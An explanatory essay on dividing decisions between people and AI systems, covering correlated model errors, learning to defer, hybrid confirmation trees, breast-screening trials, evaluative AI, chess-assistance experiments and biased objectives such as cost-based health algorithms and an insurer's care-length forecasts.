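A woman who would repay a loan applies to three banks. At each bank, a loan officer wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and the officers' mistakes are unrelated. Her chance of three refusals is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all three banks buy the same model, which also wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If it gets the same information each time, her chance of three refusals is 1 in 10. The banks make as many mistakes as before, but all three now wrongly refuse the same people.

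The loan officers could be considerably less accurate than the model and still have this advantage. If each wrongly refused 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes were independent, only 8 in 1,000 good applicants would be refused by all three. Comparing average accuracy would not reveal this. To find out whether the advantage is real, researchers would have to check how often the officers wrongly refuse the same applicants.

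AI systems' mistakes seem to coincide, even across different models. *BABA-Bench* (2026) reports a test of AI agents that act on behalf of patients in simulated settings and need various permissions to do so. An agent that missed a permission once usually missed it again when the researchers repeated the run. In seven hard settings, agents achieved everything required of them in 52 runs, but no run earned a strict pass. Each of these settings contained one permission that almost all the agents missed. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that three banks might still share the same mistakes if they bought their systems from three different companies.

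Several people can also make the same mistake. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the school's selectors had apparently done so for years. An applicant gains little from facing several selectors if they share a prejudice. A single program is also easier to correct than a group of selectors, provided somebody notices the fault.

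Critics reply that where people do err differently, the variation is itself unfair. Federal judges in the United States used to follow binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. One study Huq cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Two people who have done the same thing shouldn't serve different terms because they were assigned different judges, and the variation doesn't seem to benefit the one with the longer sentence.

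Correlated error is a much better argument for keeping the final decision with a person in loans, jobs and second medical opinions than in sentencing. When lenders make different mistakes, an applicant wrongly refused by one bank can try another. A defendant gets one judge and, apart from an appeal, has no second chance at a different decision.

Variation does help courts in one way, by letting people learn from it. The study of New York bail decisions could test its model only by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. If a single rule had jailed the same sort of defendant everywhere, nobody could have seen how such defendants behave when released. But a court could also learn this by releasing a few of them at random, and banks could deliberately use models that err in different ways. The argument therefore supports having a variety of decision-makers, which need not be human.

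### Going back

Another worry is what the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls "technological–legal lock-in". *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with an Estonian project to have AI decide claims of €7,000 or less, with an appeal to a human judge. Suppose that after 20 years of such a system, lawyers have learned to write for the software, the courts have stopped recruiting junior judges, and the judges who hear appeals have never handled an ordinary small claim. If the public then decided that the system was unjust, the state would have nobody ready to take over.

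The rules could also become harder to change, because a program needs a fully specified goal, whereas a judge can apply a loose standard such as "reasonable" a little differently as society changes. Huq accepts that this flexibility can be valuable but thinks other institutions could revise the rules instead.

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, dropped a machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and returned to human choices after pressure from residents. Going back can be a mistake, and in Flint people found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had. The federal judges got their discretion back in 2005. Neither case is good evidence of what happens when people resume making decisions after a generation without practice. The judges, for example, had continued to pass sentences throughout.

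The risk of lock-in is a reason to keep some decisions, though not all, with doctors even if the program decides better today. The hospital might need their judgement later, if the program fails or people come to want something different from it. At the hospital's error rates, leaving all of 1,000 cases to the doctors would cause 100 extra mistakes. Leaving them a random 5% would cause about five and keep at least some of the doctors in practice. The 50 patients in that 5% would face twice the other patients' risk of a wrong decision, mostly for the benefit of future patients, and they might reasonably refuse.

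## The case for dividing decisions between people and AI

The hospital can divide its 1,000 patients between the doctors and the program. Suppose 200 of the patients have recently had surgery. The program makes 60 of its 100 mistakes on these patients, and the doctors make 20 of their 200 mistakes on them. If the doctors decide for the surgical patients and the program decides for the other 800, together they would make 20 + 40 = 60 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone.

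People who favour dividing decisions think a doctor and a program tend to make mistakes on different kinds of cases, because they work from different evidence. Dividing decisions gains nothing when they go wrong on the same kinds of cases. For example, if the doctors had made 70 of their mistakes on the surgical patients, the hospital should have given every patient to the program.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

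Real patients don't arrive sorted into groups like these, so a program needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass to a person, which is called deferral. The simplest rule, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, is to pass on a case whenever the program's confidence in its answer is below a set threshold.

Whether a program should pass a case to a person depends on how well that person would judge it, as well as on how confident the program is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that often misses melanomas without pigment. If the doctor misses them even more often, passing her these cases does harm, and the program should decide them itself even when it is unsure. If she knows some other disease very well, the program should pass those cases on even when it is fairly confident. They proposed "learning to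 defer", which trains the program on the doctor's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. By the same reasoning, they argued that a program should keep more of a group's cases if the doctor is biased against that group and the program is less so.

For each new patient, the program finds its best answer and estimates the chance that this answer is right. It then estimates the chance that the doctor would be right, judging by past decisions on similar patients. It passes the case on if

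P(doctor is right, given this case) ≥ P(program's best answer is right, given this case).

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that giving each case to whichever of the program or the doctor is more likely to be right minimises the total number of errors. If the program is 75% sure that a woman has no clot, and doctors have been right about 85% of similar patients, a doctor decides. If the program is 90% sure, the program decides. The method can also treat some errors as worse than others and include a penalty for using the doctor's time.

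The two estimates could come from separately trained models, but Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can fail. For example, a hospital might have two groups of patients and a program so simple that it can learn only one pattern. The doctor makes no mistakes with the larger group. A program trained on all the patients has to fit both groups and does badly with each. If the hospital trains the program together with the part that assigns each case to the doctor or the program, the larger group can go to the doctor and the program can learn the pattern in the smaller one. The program that does best on its own may therefore be a poor choice for sharing work with a doctor.

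### Records and stable conditions

Deferral needs a record of people's decisions on cases where the right answer later became known. Such records are scarce. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting them and tested their method on partly synthetic data. They suggested pooling many people's decisions, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. But a program trained on pooled records could send a difficult case to a doctor who is unusually bad at such cases. Records also can't help with decisions that have no ground truth, such as whether to detain a defendant.

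Deferral may also miss facts that only a person would discover. The doctors' 85% reflects what they usually learn by talking to patients and relatives, but nobody can tell from it that this woman's sister knows about a fall. If the program keeps the case, perhaps nobody asks the sister. Deferral therefore makes good use of what doctors find out in types of case where they often find something, but it may miss the rare exception in a case that looks routine.

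Most deferral methods also assume that a person is equally reliable throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of women without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.7% in the late morning. A program that relied on their average accuracy for the day would send them too few cases early on and too many later.

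Mou and colleagues built a system that takes the time and the expert's recent results into account. They tested it on a standard image-labelling task, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session the way three real annotators' accuracy did. Its overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a system that ignored time. Nearly all of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance, so it may not carry over to a doctor who has an unexpectedly bad day.

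Another difficulty is that the system can measure the expert's performance only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending them after a bad morning, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her a few anyway. A hospital that already leaves a random 5% of cases to its doctors, to keep them in practice, would get this information without sending them any more cases. It would also have a running record of each doctor's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues think it should use only to assign cases, not to monitor staff.

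### Why two good opinions can make a bad one

Deferral uses one opinion per case, which seems wasteful. Both opinions could instead be combined, for example by averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule of this kind is safe. They assumed that both parties are calibrated. For example, when a calibrated doctor gives patients an 80% chance of a clot, 80% of them have one.

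Here are two invented hospitals with 100 patients each:

| Doctor's probability of a clot | Program's probability of a clot | Patients | Clots at hospital A | Clots at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At both hospitals, the doctor and the program are calibrated, and each gets 70 patients right if they diagnose a clot whenever their probability is above 50%. If the hospitals instead follow whichever of the two is more confident, Hospital B gets 80 patients right. Hospital A gets only 60, because the more confident one is wrong whenever the two disagree. Averaging the probabilities gives the same results.

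No one can tell the two hospitals apart from the doctor's and the program's separate records, let alone from their average accuracy. Someone has to compare both parties' answers for the same patients. Hospital A would then find that a disagreement always means no clot, and it could get 80 patients right too. More generally, the theorem shows that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. A hospital without joint records therefore can't rule out being like hospital A, though the theorem doesn't show that hospital A is typical.

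The one exception is when the doctor is certain. If she is never wrong when certain, a hospital can safely let the program decide and let her overrule it only in those cases. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be right much less than 95% of the time when the program disagrees with her. Joseph Raz similarly suggests that an authority's directives might not be binding when they are clearly mistaken.

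Whether a person and an AI decide better together than either does alone depends on how their mistakes are related. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that, if any answer they agree on stands, the combination beats both of them when two conditions are met, and only then. The person must be right more often than not when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, and the AI must be right more often than not when the decision sides with the AI. Decisions met both conditions and beat both parties in three of seven clinical studies, and in all three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate to begin with, and clinicians who stuck to their own answer against it were wrong more often than right.

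### A second person to break ties

A clinician who has already given an answer may not be the best judge of whether the AI's answer is better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing in a second person instead, through a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI first judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final. At least one person has therefore always chosen the outcome. Unlike deferral, the tree needs no record of past errors.

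Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. They used ten datasets with 41,809 human judgements on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In 16 further comparisons the AI also explained its advice, and the tree still did better in 11. It did worse in three, all on detecting fake hotel reviews. People judged these reviews correctly only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

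When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the AI was right, the tree was right 10.4 points more often, and it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker supported that person only 47% of the time, whereas people with AI advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. But if the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker chose the AI's answer 71% of the time, while people with AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time. A hospital whose program rarely errs, but errs by missing fatal clots, might reasonably prefer giving people AI advice despite the lower average accuracy.

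The comparison also somewhat favours the tree, which sometimes uses two people where the advice arrangement uses one. According to the main text, 22% to 49% of cases need a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset, though a table in the same paper gives 20% for one of them. Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing judgements that people had made separately for earlier studies. In a live trial, the first judge might be less careful if they expected a check, and a tiebreaker might take more care knowing that the case was disputed.

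### When the tree should give way to the AI

The tree's accuracy is easy to calculate if everyone's errors are independent. Write h for the chance that a person is right and a for the chance that the AI is right. The tree reaches the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if one of them is right and the tiebreaker is too:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

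With people right 70% of the time and the AI right 80% of the time, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%, which is higher than either alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree improves to 86.8% but is less accurate than the AI alone. The next table keeps people at 70% and adds a vote among three people for comparison.

| AI alone | Three people voting | Tree | Cases that need a tiebreaker |
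|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.4% | 74.2% | 46% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 86.8% | 34% |

When the AI is weak, the hospital does best to have three people vote. When the AI is a little better than a person, the tree is best, and it's cheaper than the vote. Beyond a certain accuracy, the AI should decide alone, because letting two people outvote it does more harm than good. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it, so the threshold is how often two people are right when they agree. If each is right 70% of the time, both are right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree they are right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the time.

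This crossover rises to about 94% if each person is right 80% of the time, so skilled staff remain useful for much longer as AI improves. It falls if people tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. If the second person always repeats the first one's answer, the tree is no better than one person and the crossover drops from 84.5% to 70%.

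Real datasets seem to lie beyond the crossover quite often. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, the tree beat a vote among three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for predicting rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

As AI improves, full automation therefore overtakes the tree, much as it overtakes the advised doctor in the model of Amin and colleagues. The tree falls behind because it gives each person's vote the same weight as the AI's, however good the AI becomes, and not because people misread the AI's advice, which they never see. A hospital could make the AI harder to outvote by requiring three people to disagree with it independently before they overrule it. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, this rule would raise accuracy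 to 91%, because three people who agree are right 92.7% of the time. The hospital would need about one and a half people per case on average, because it would ask the second and third only if everyone before them had disagreed with the AI. Whether one extra correct decision per 100 is worth that much of its doctors' time depends on the decision.

### Breast screening

Breast screening suits this kind of division unusually well. Many programmes already have two people read each mammogram and others resolve disagreements, and they later find out which women had cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records of 45,602 women from two London centres to test replacing the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases that needed it, and they could see the AI's assessment.

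The arrangement with AI found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that came to light over the following three years. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, and Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%. But a study of existing images may understate the extra work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations can underestimate how often people and AI disagree.

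The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct warnings about 93 women, 52 of whom had cancers that screening staff found only at the next round. This is the reverse of the tree's weakness, because here people overruled an AI that had detected something they couldn't see. Their mistakes were partly excusable, since in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was on record, the AI had recalled the right woman but marked the wrong place. The arbitrators also removed many false alarms, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

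Other programmes have tried dividing the work in live care. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a Scottish study of 10,889 women in which the AI could flag a mammogram for another look after human readers had passed it, but could not clear anyone by itself. It flagged 1,345, and the staff who reviewed them recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed. These reviews added work, but de Vries and colleagues calculated that if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, total reading would fall by up to 31% and the 11 extra cancers would still be found. They also cite MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 80,000 women in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.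 AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women than routine screening, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

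## The case for helping people without naming a choice

In a hybrid confirmation tree, the AI doesn't help people make their own judgements. Some researchers want AI to help a doctor while she is still deciding, by showing her evidence, warning her that a case needs care or shortening her list of options, without telling her what to do. They argue that once a program has recommended a treatment, the doctor thinks mostly about whether to accept it and too little about the alternatives.

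### Evidence for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, and for and against any other option you raise, but never tells you which to choose. When the audience at one of Miller's talks had to pick between the two, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. They might choose differently at work, because in experiments Miller cites, people least liked the designs that made them think hardest.

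Most decision software recommends an option, as Bluster does, and Miller thinks this is why people either ignore it or follow it blindly. Adding an explanation often doesn't help, because many people don't read it closely and it usually gives reasons only for the recommended option. A doctor who favours another treatment therefore learns little about whether that treatment is any good.

Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", works like Prudence. In one example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that. She still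 has to weigh the evidence and make the diagnosis.

This resembles how good doctors already work. Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best trainees quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. But a doctor who never thinks of a lung clot won't ask for evidence about one, so Miller allows the program to suggest options, though the shorter its list, the closer it comes to making a recommendation.

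Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a system of this kind. It gives each finding a weight:

weight = log (how common the finding is if the option is true / how common it is otherwise)

For example, if 30% of patients with a lung clot have a swollen leg and 10% of other patients do, a swollen leg has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1, in favour of a clot. If 30% of patients with a clot have a normal oxygen level and 60% of other patients do, a normal level has a weight of about −0.7. For a patient with both findings, the weights add up to about +0.4 if the findings are independent. A doctor who knows that an old injury caused the swelling can ignore that weight and keep the other, which she couldn't do if she were given only a recommendation.

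In the experiments, people without special expertise judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, and another saw only that evidence. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without the AI's answer. Participants gave each band a probability, so the researchers could penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The third group made the best decisions. It followed the AI's mistakes less often than the first group, but rejected slightly more of the AI's right answers.

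This supports Miller, but the third group could often have worked out the AI's answer, because that answer was roughly the price band with the highest total weight. The experiment therefore shows that people may do better when they have to find the answer in the evidence, but we learn less from it about what happens when they can't.

### Warnings and named moves in chess

Chess programs play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to measure the quality of a player's decisions precisely. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told players when a moment was critical but left them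 to find the move. In the rest, it gave no help.

When the AI named the move, players did best at the critical moment but made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. After a warning, they improved less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after a named move the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who finds a strong move herself has usually thought about what comes next, while one who copies it may reach the new position without a plan. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the named moves without calculating. The effect may also limit learning. In a 12-week experiment described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students who received only warnings improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also ask for the best move.

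Players did better when warned that a position contained a strong move, and better still when told the move. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of named moves from warnings alone. Novices got less, presumably because a warning isn't much use to someone who can't find the move. Giving up some of the benefit now may be worthwhile for a doctor who will later have to decide alone, but it is harder to justify to the patient she is currently treating.

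The move itself could also be part of the problem, because a chess program's best move assumes perfect play afterwards and may lead to a position that the player can't handle. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tried recommending the move most likely to lead to a win for a player of a given strength, which they estimated from millions of human games. Twenty players played 600 games, each starting just after a move by a typical human, by the chess engine Stockfish or by the new method. Players rated below 2000 did better after the new method's moves than after Stockfish's, while the strongest players did equally well after both.

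No one in this study had chosen the opening move, so the difference between the two methods comes from the positions, not from players getting lazy under one of them. Part of the uncharted-waters problem might therefore disappear if the AI recommended a move better suited to the person, which would be a reason to improve recommendations rather than stop making them. A doctor does something similar when she chooses a slightly less effective drug because the patient is more likely to take it correctly. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) also shows, in a theoretical model, that suggesting the ideal action can leave a person worse off than giving no help.

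The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate, because Narayanan and colleagues picked positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 percentage points. In simulations from ordinary positions, the new method's advantage was only a little over two points for weak players and about 0.3 for strong ones.

### Time, effort and lost accuracy

Reading evidence takes longer than reading an answer. If a doctor needs five extra minutes per patient, she will spend another 83 hours on 1,000 patients. Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more mental effort than recommendations do, and admits that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach mainly for experts who make high-stakes decisions and have time to explore their options.

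Naming an action is better when there is no time to deliberate. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* gives the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs to know which way to turn. Miller also accepts that recommendations may work best when an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale.

How much accuracy is lost by not naming a choice depends on how good the AI is. At the hospital with 1,000 cases, showing the doctors evidence might reduce their mistakes from 200 to 130, which would be a large improvement, but the AI alone would make 100.

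This comparison assumes that each case has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the patient wants, but a patient's treatment threshold depends partly on how much she dreads bleeding. If the program gives her the probability and the likely effects of each option, she can apply her own values. The case against naming a choice is much stronger here than for reading a scan, where the patient just wants the right answer.

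### Removing options and adjusting the help

The AI can save people some of this effort by removing the worst options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game about fighting a forest fire. At each turn, the player puts out one burning square on a map, trying to save as many healthy squares as possible. An AI scores each burning square from 0 to 1, and the player can choose only from those whose scores are close to the best.

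A setting called ε (epsilon) controls how close a square's score must be to the best score to stay available. If four squares score 1.00, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60, an ε of 0.10 leaves the first three, apart from a small random adjustment. An ε of 1 lets the player choose any burning square, while an ε of 0 normally leaves only the AI's top-scoring square, so the player has no real choice. The researchers can try many settings and keep the one with the best results. Since the range includes both extremes, the best setting should do at least as well on average as the player or the AI alone.

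Across 1,600 participants and 16,000 games, players at the best setting scored 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. Letting the AI play alone would therefore have achieved most of the improvement over unaided players. The best setting was easy to find because the games are short and harmless, whereas a hospital would have to try different settings on patients and wait to see what happened to them.

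The system also gives people less freedom than an ordinary recommendation, which they can override. If a hospital program removed "wait" from the list and the woman's sister then mentioned the head injury, the doctor couldn't choose to wait. Miller's skin program avoids this problem by highlighting the likely diagnoses and leaving the rest on the screen.

Another approach is to vary the help from case to case. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from feedback which actions work best, to choose whether to give a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. The program's choice depended on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking hard, and how confident the AI was. According to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, the researchers tested the system in online experiments with 316 and 964 people,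 who chose suitable exercise for fictional patients.

When the researchers trained the system to improve accuracy, people using it made better decisions than people who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This is evidence against always recommending a choice, but not evidence that an AI should never recommend one, because the system could give a full recommendation when that seemed likely to help.

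The researchers could also train the system to help people learn. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint of the work, reports consistent gains in accuracy but only partial success with learning. An employer might therefore have to choose between better decisions now and more capable staff later. The staff may not know which their employer chose.

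### Choosing which facts to show

A medical record may contain hundreds of facts, and a doctor can't read them all. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) propose that a program pick out the few that matter most for the case. The doctor would still have to interpret them, combine them with what she knows and decide. The highlighted facts come straight from the record, whereas a language model's summary may contain errors.

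They tested the idea in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and no human participants. A simulated reader saw some of a home's features and estimated its value and its other features. The table gives the reader's average loss, a measure of error that equals 1 when the reader sees nothing.

| What the reader sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same 10 features for every home | 0.385 |
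| 10 features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| Features chosen for each home until another would not help | 0.132 |

Choosing which features to show for each home more than halved the loss and worked better than showing every feature. Showing more features can make the reader's estimate worse because the reader assumes that homes follow the usual patterns. A feature that normally goes with a high price will mislead the reader about a low-priced home that has it.

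But the program had access to each home's recorded value when it chose what to show. Although it couldn't show the value itself, it could pick the facts that would lead the reader to the right answer. A program in real use would have to rely on its own estimate. Guo and Spiess also tried a simpler method that didn't use the recorded value and showed each home's ten most unusual features. Its loss was 0.460, worse than showing the same ten features every time. But this method also ignored how the features relate to one another, so a better one might do well without the recorded value.

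The same technique can lead a reader to a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor starts with a 25% estimate that the woman has a clot, and her record contains six unrelated findings. The first three are each twice as common in people with a clot as in people without one, and the last three are each half as common. If the doctor sees all six, they cancel out and her estimate stays at 25%. If the program shows only the first three, her estimate rises to about 73%. If it shows only the last three, her estimate falls to 4%. If she treats patients whose risk is above 20%, she would treat the woman after seeing the first three findings but not after seeing the last three, even though every fact on the screen was true and the program recommended nothing.

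Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different goals could deceive people in this way. A reader who knows how the program chooses can partly protect herself by asking why it left something out. But Guo and Spiess also show that a method designed for such readers can work very badly for people who take the facts at face value. The doctor could read the full record instead, but she needed the program because she didn't have time to do that.

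## Whose goals the recommended choice serves

A program can only recommend the best choice for some goal, and somebody has to pick the goal. The hospital's program recommends treating the woman with the suspected lung clot because it counts the benefit as 4 and the harm as 1, which sets the threshold for treatment at 0.20, below her clot probability of 0.25. But perhaps her father died of a bleed, and she counts the harm as 2. Her threshold is then 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33, and she should wait, even though her record and her probability of a clot are the same as before.

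If her fear of bleeding also makes treatment less attractive when she does have a clot, the benefit might fall to 3. The threshold would then be 0.40.

She and the hospital disagree only when a patient's probability lies between their two thresholds. If a scan moved her probability to 0.02 or 0.95, they would agree. Better predictions can therefore settle some disputes about values, but not all. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one might know exactly what each treatment would do and still find the choice hard.

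### Spending as a stand-in for need

The hospital's program is at least meant to measure the patient's health. Other programs measure something easier, which their designers assume amounts to the same thing.

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so they use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

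The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients' care would cost the most. It didn't use race, but Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

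Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did well when judged against its own target, cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The researchers then trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second model's highest-scoring 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first model's. Which model a hospital should prefer depends on whether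 it wants to find expensive patients or sick ones.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. Human review of the output doesn't seem to be a reliable way to fix a badly chosen goal.

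Changing the goal worked much better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When the goal became an index combining health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

Illness is itself a stand-in for benefit, though, because the places should go to the patients who would gain the most from them. A very sick patient may gain less from an extra nurse than a moderately sick one who keeps missing appointments. To choose patients by how much they would gain, the hospital would have to estimate how each would do with and without the programme, which is harder than predicting who will be ill.

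### Goals left out

A program's objective can also be sensible but incomplete. Economists use the term "omitted payoffs" for results that matter to the decision-maker but are left out of the objective. The simulated release rule for New York's courts, for example, ranked defendants by their risk of missing a court date. A judge may also care whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed, or who would look after his children.

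When the choice is close, a small omission can change it. In the original clot example, treatment beats waiting 8.5 to 8.25. But the woman may have an operation tomorrow that she has waited a year for and that the anticoagulant would postpone. If avoiding that delay is worth more than 0.25 points to her, she should wait for the scan.

A researcher who knows only a program's goal could count a doctor's override of its recommendation as a mistake. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes research at Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Workers sometimes chose a smaller box because they could see that the items would fold or compress, which the software ignored. They also sometimes chose a larger box, possibly because it took less effort to pack. Choosing a smaller box used better information to serve the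 company's goal, while choosing a larger one probably served the workers' own goal at some cost to the company.

So adding an omitted payoff to the program isn't always a good idea. A doctor who overrides the program to save her patient's operation has a better reason than one who wants to finish her shift on time. People could also excuse any mistake by naming a goal afterwards. One way to check is to see whether their decisions fit that goal. If judges are protecting defendants' jobs, for example, they should release employed defendants more often than unemployed ones with the same risk.

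### An insurer's forecast

The organisation that buys a program usually decides what to use it for, and the organisation's interests may conflict with those of the people affected. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company.

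The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

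With a target like that, staff have to treat the forecast almost as an order. If patients like Lokken need 20 days on average, some will need 15 and others 30. Stopping payment on the forecast day can be too early for someone who heals slowly, even if the forecast is accurate for the group. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves staff almost no room for exceptions unless they can offset long stays with short ones.

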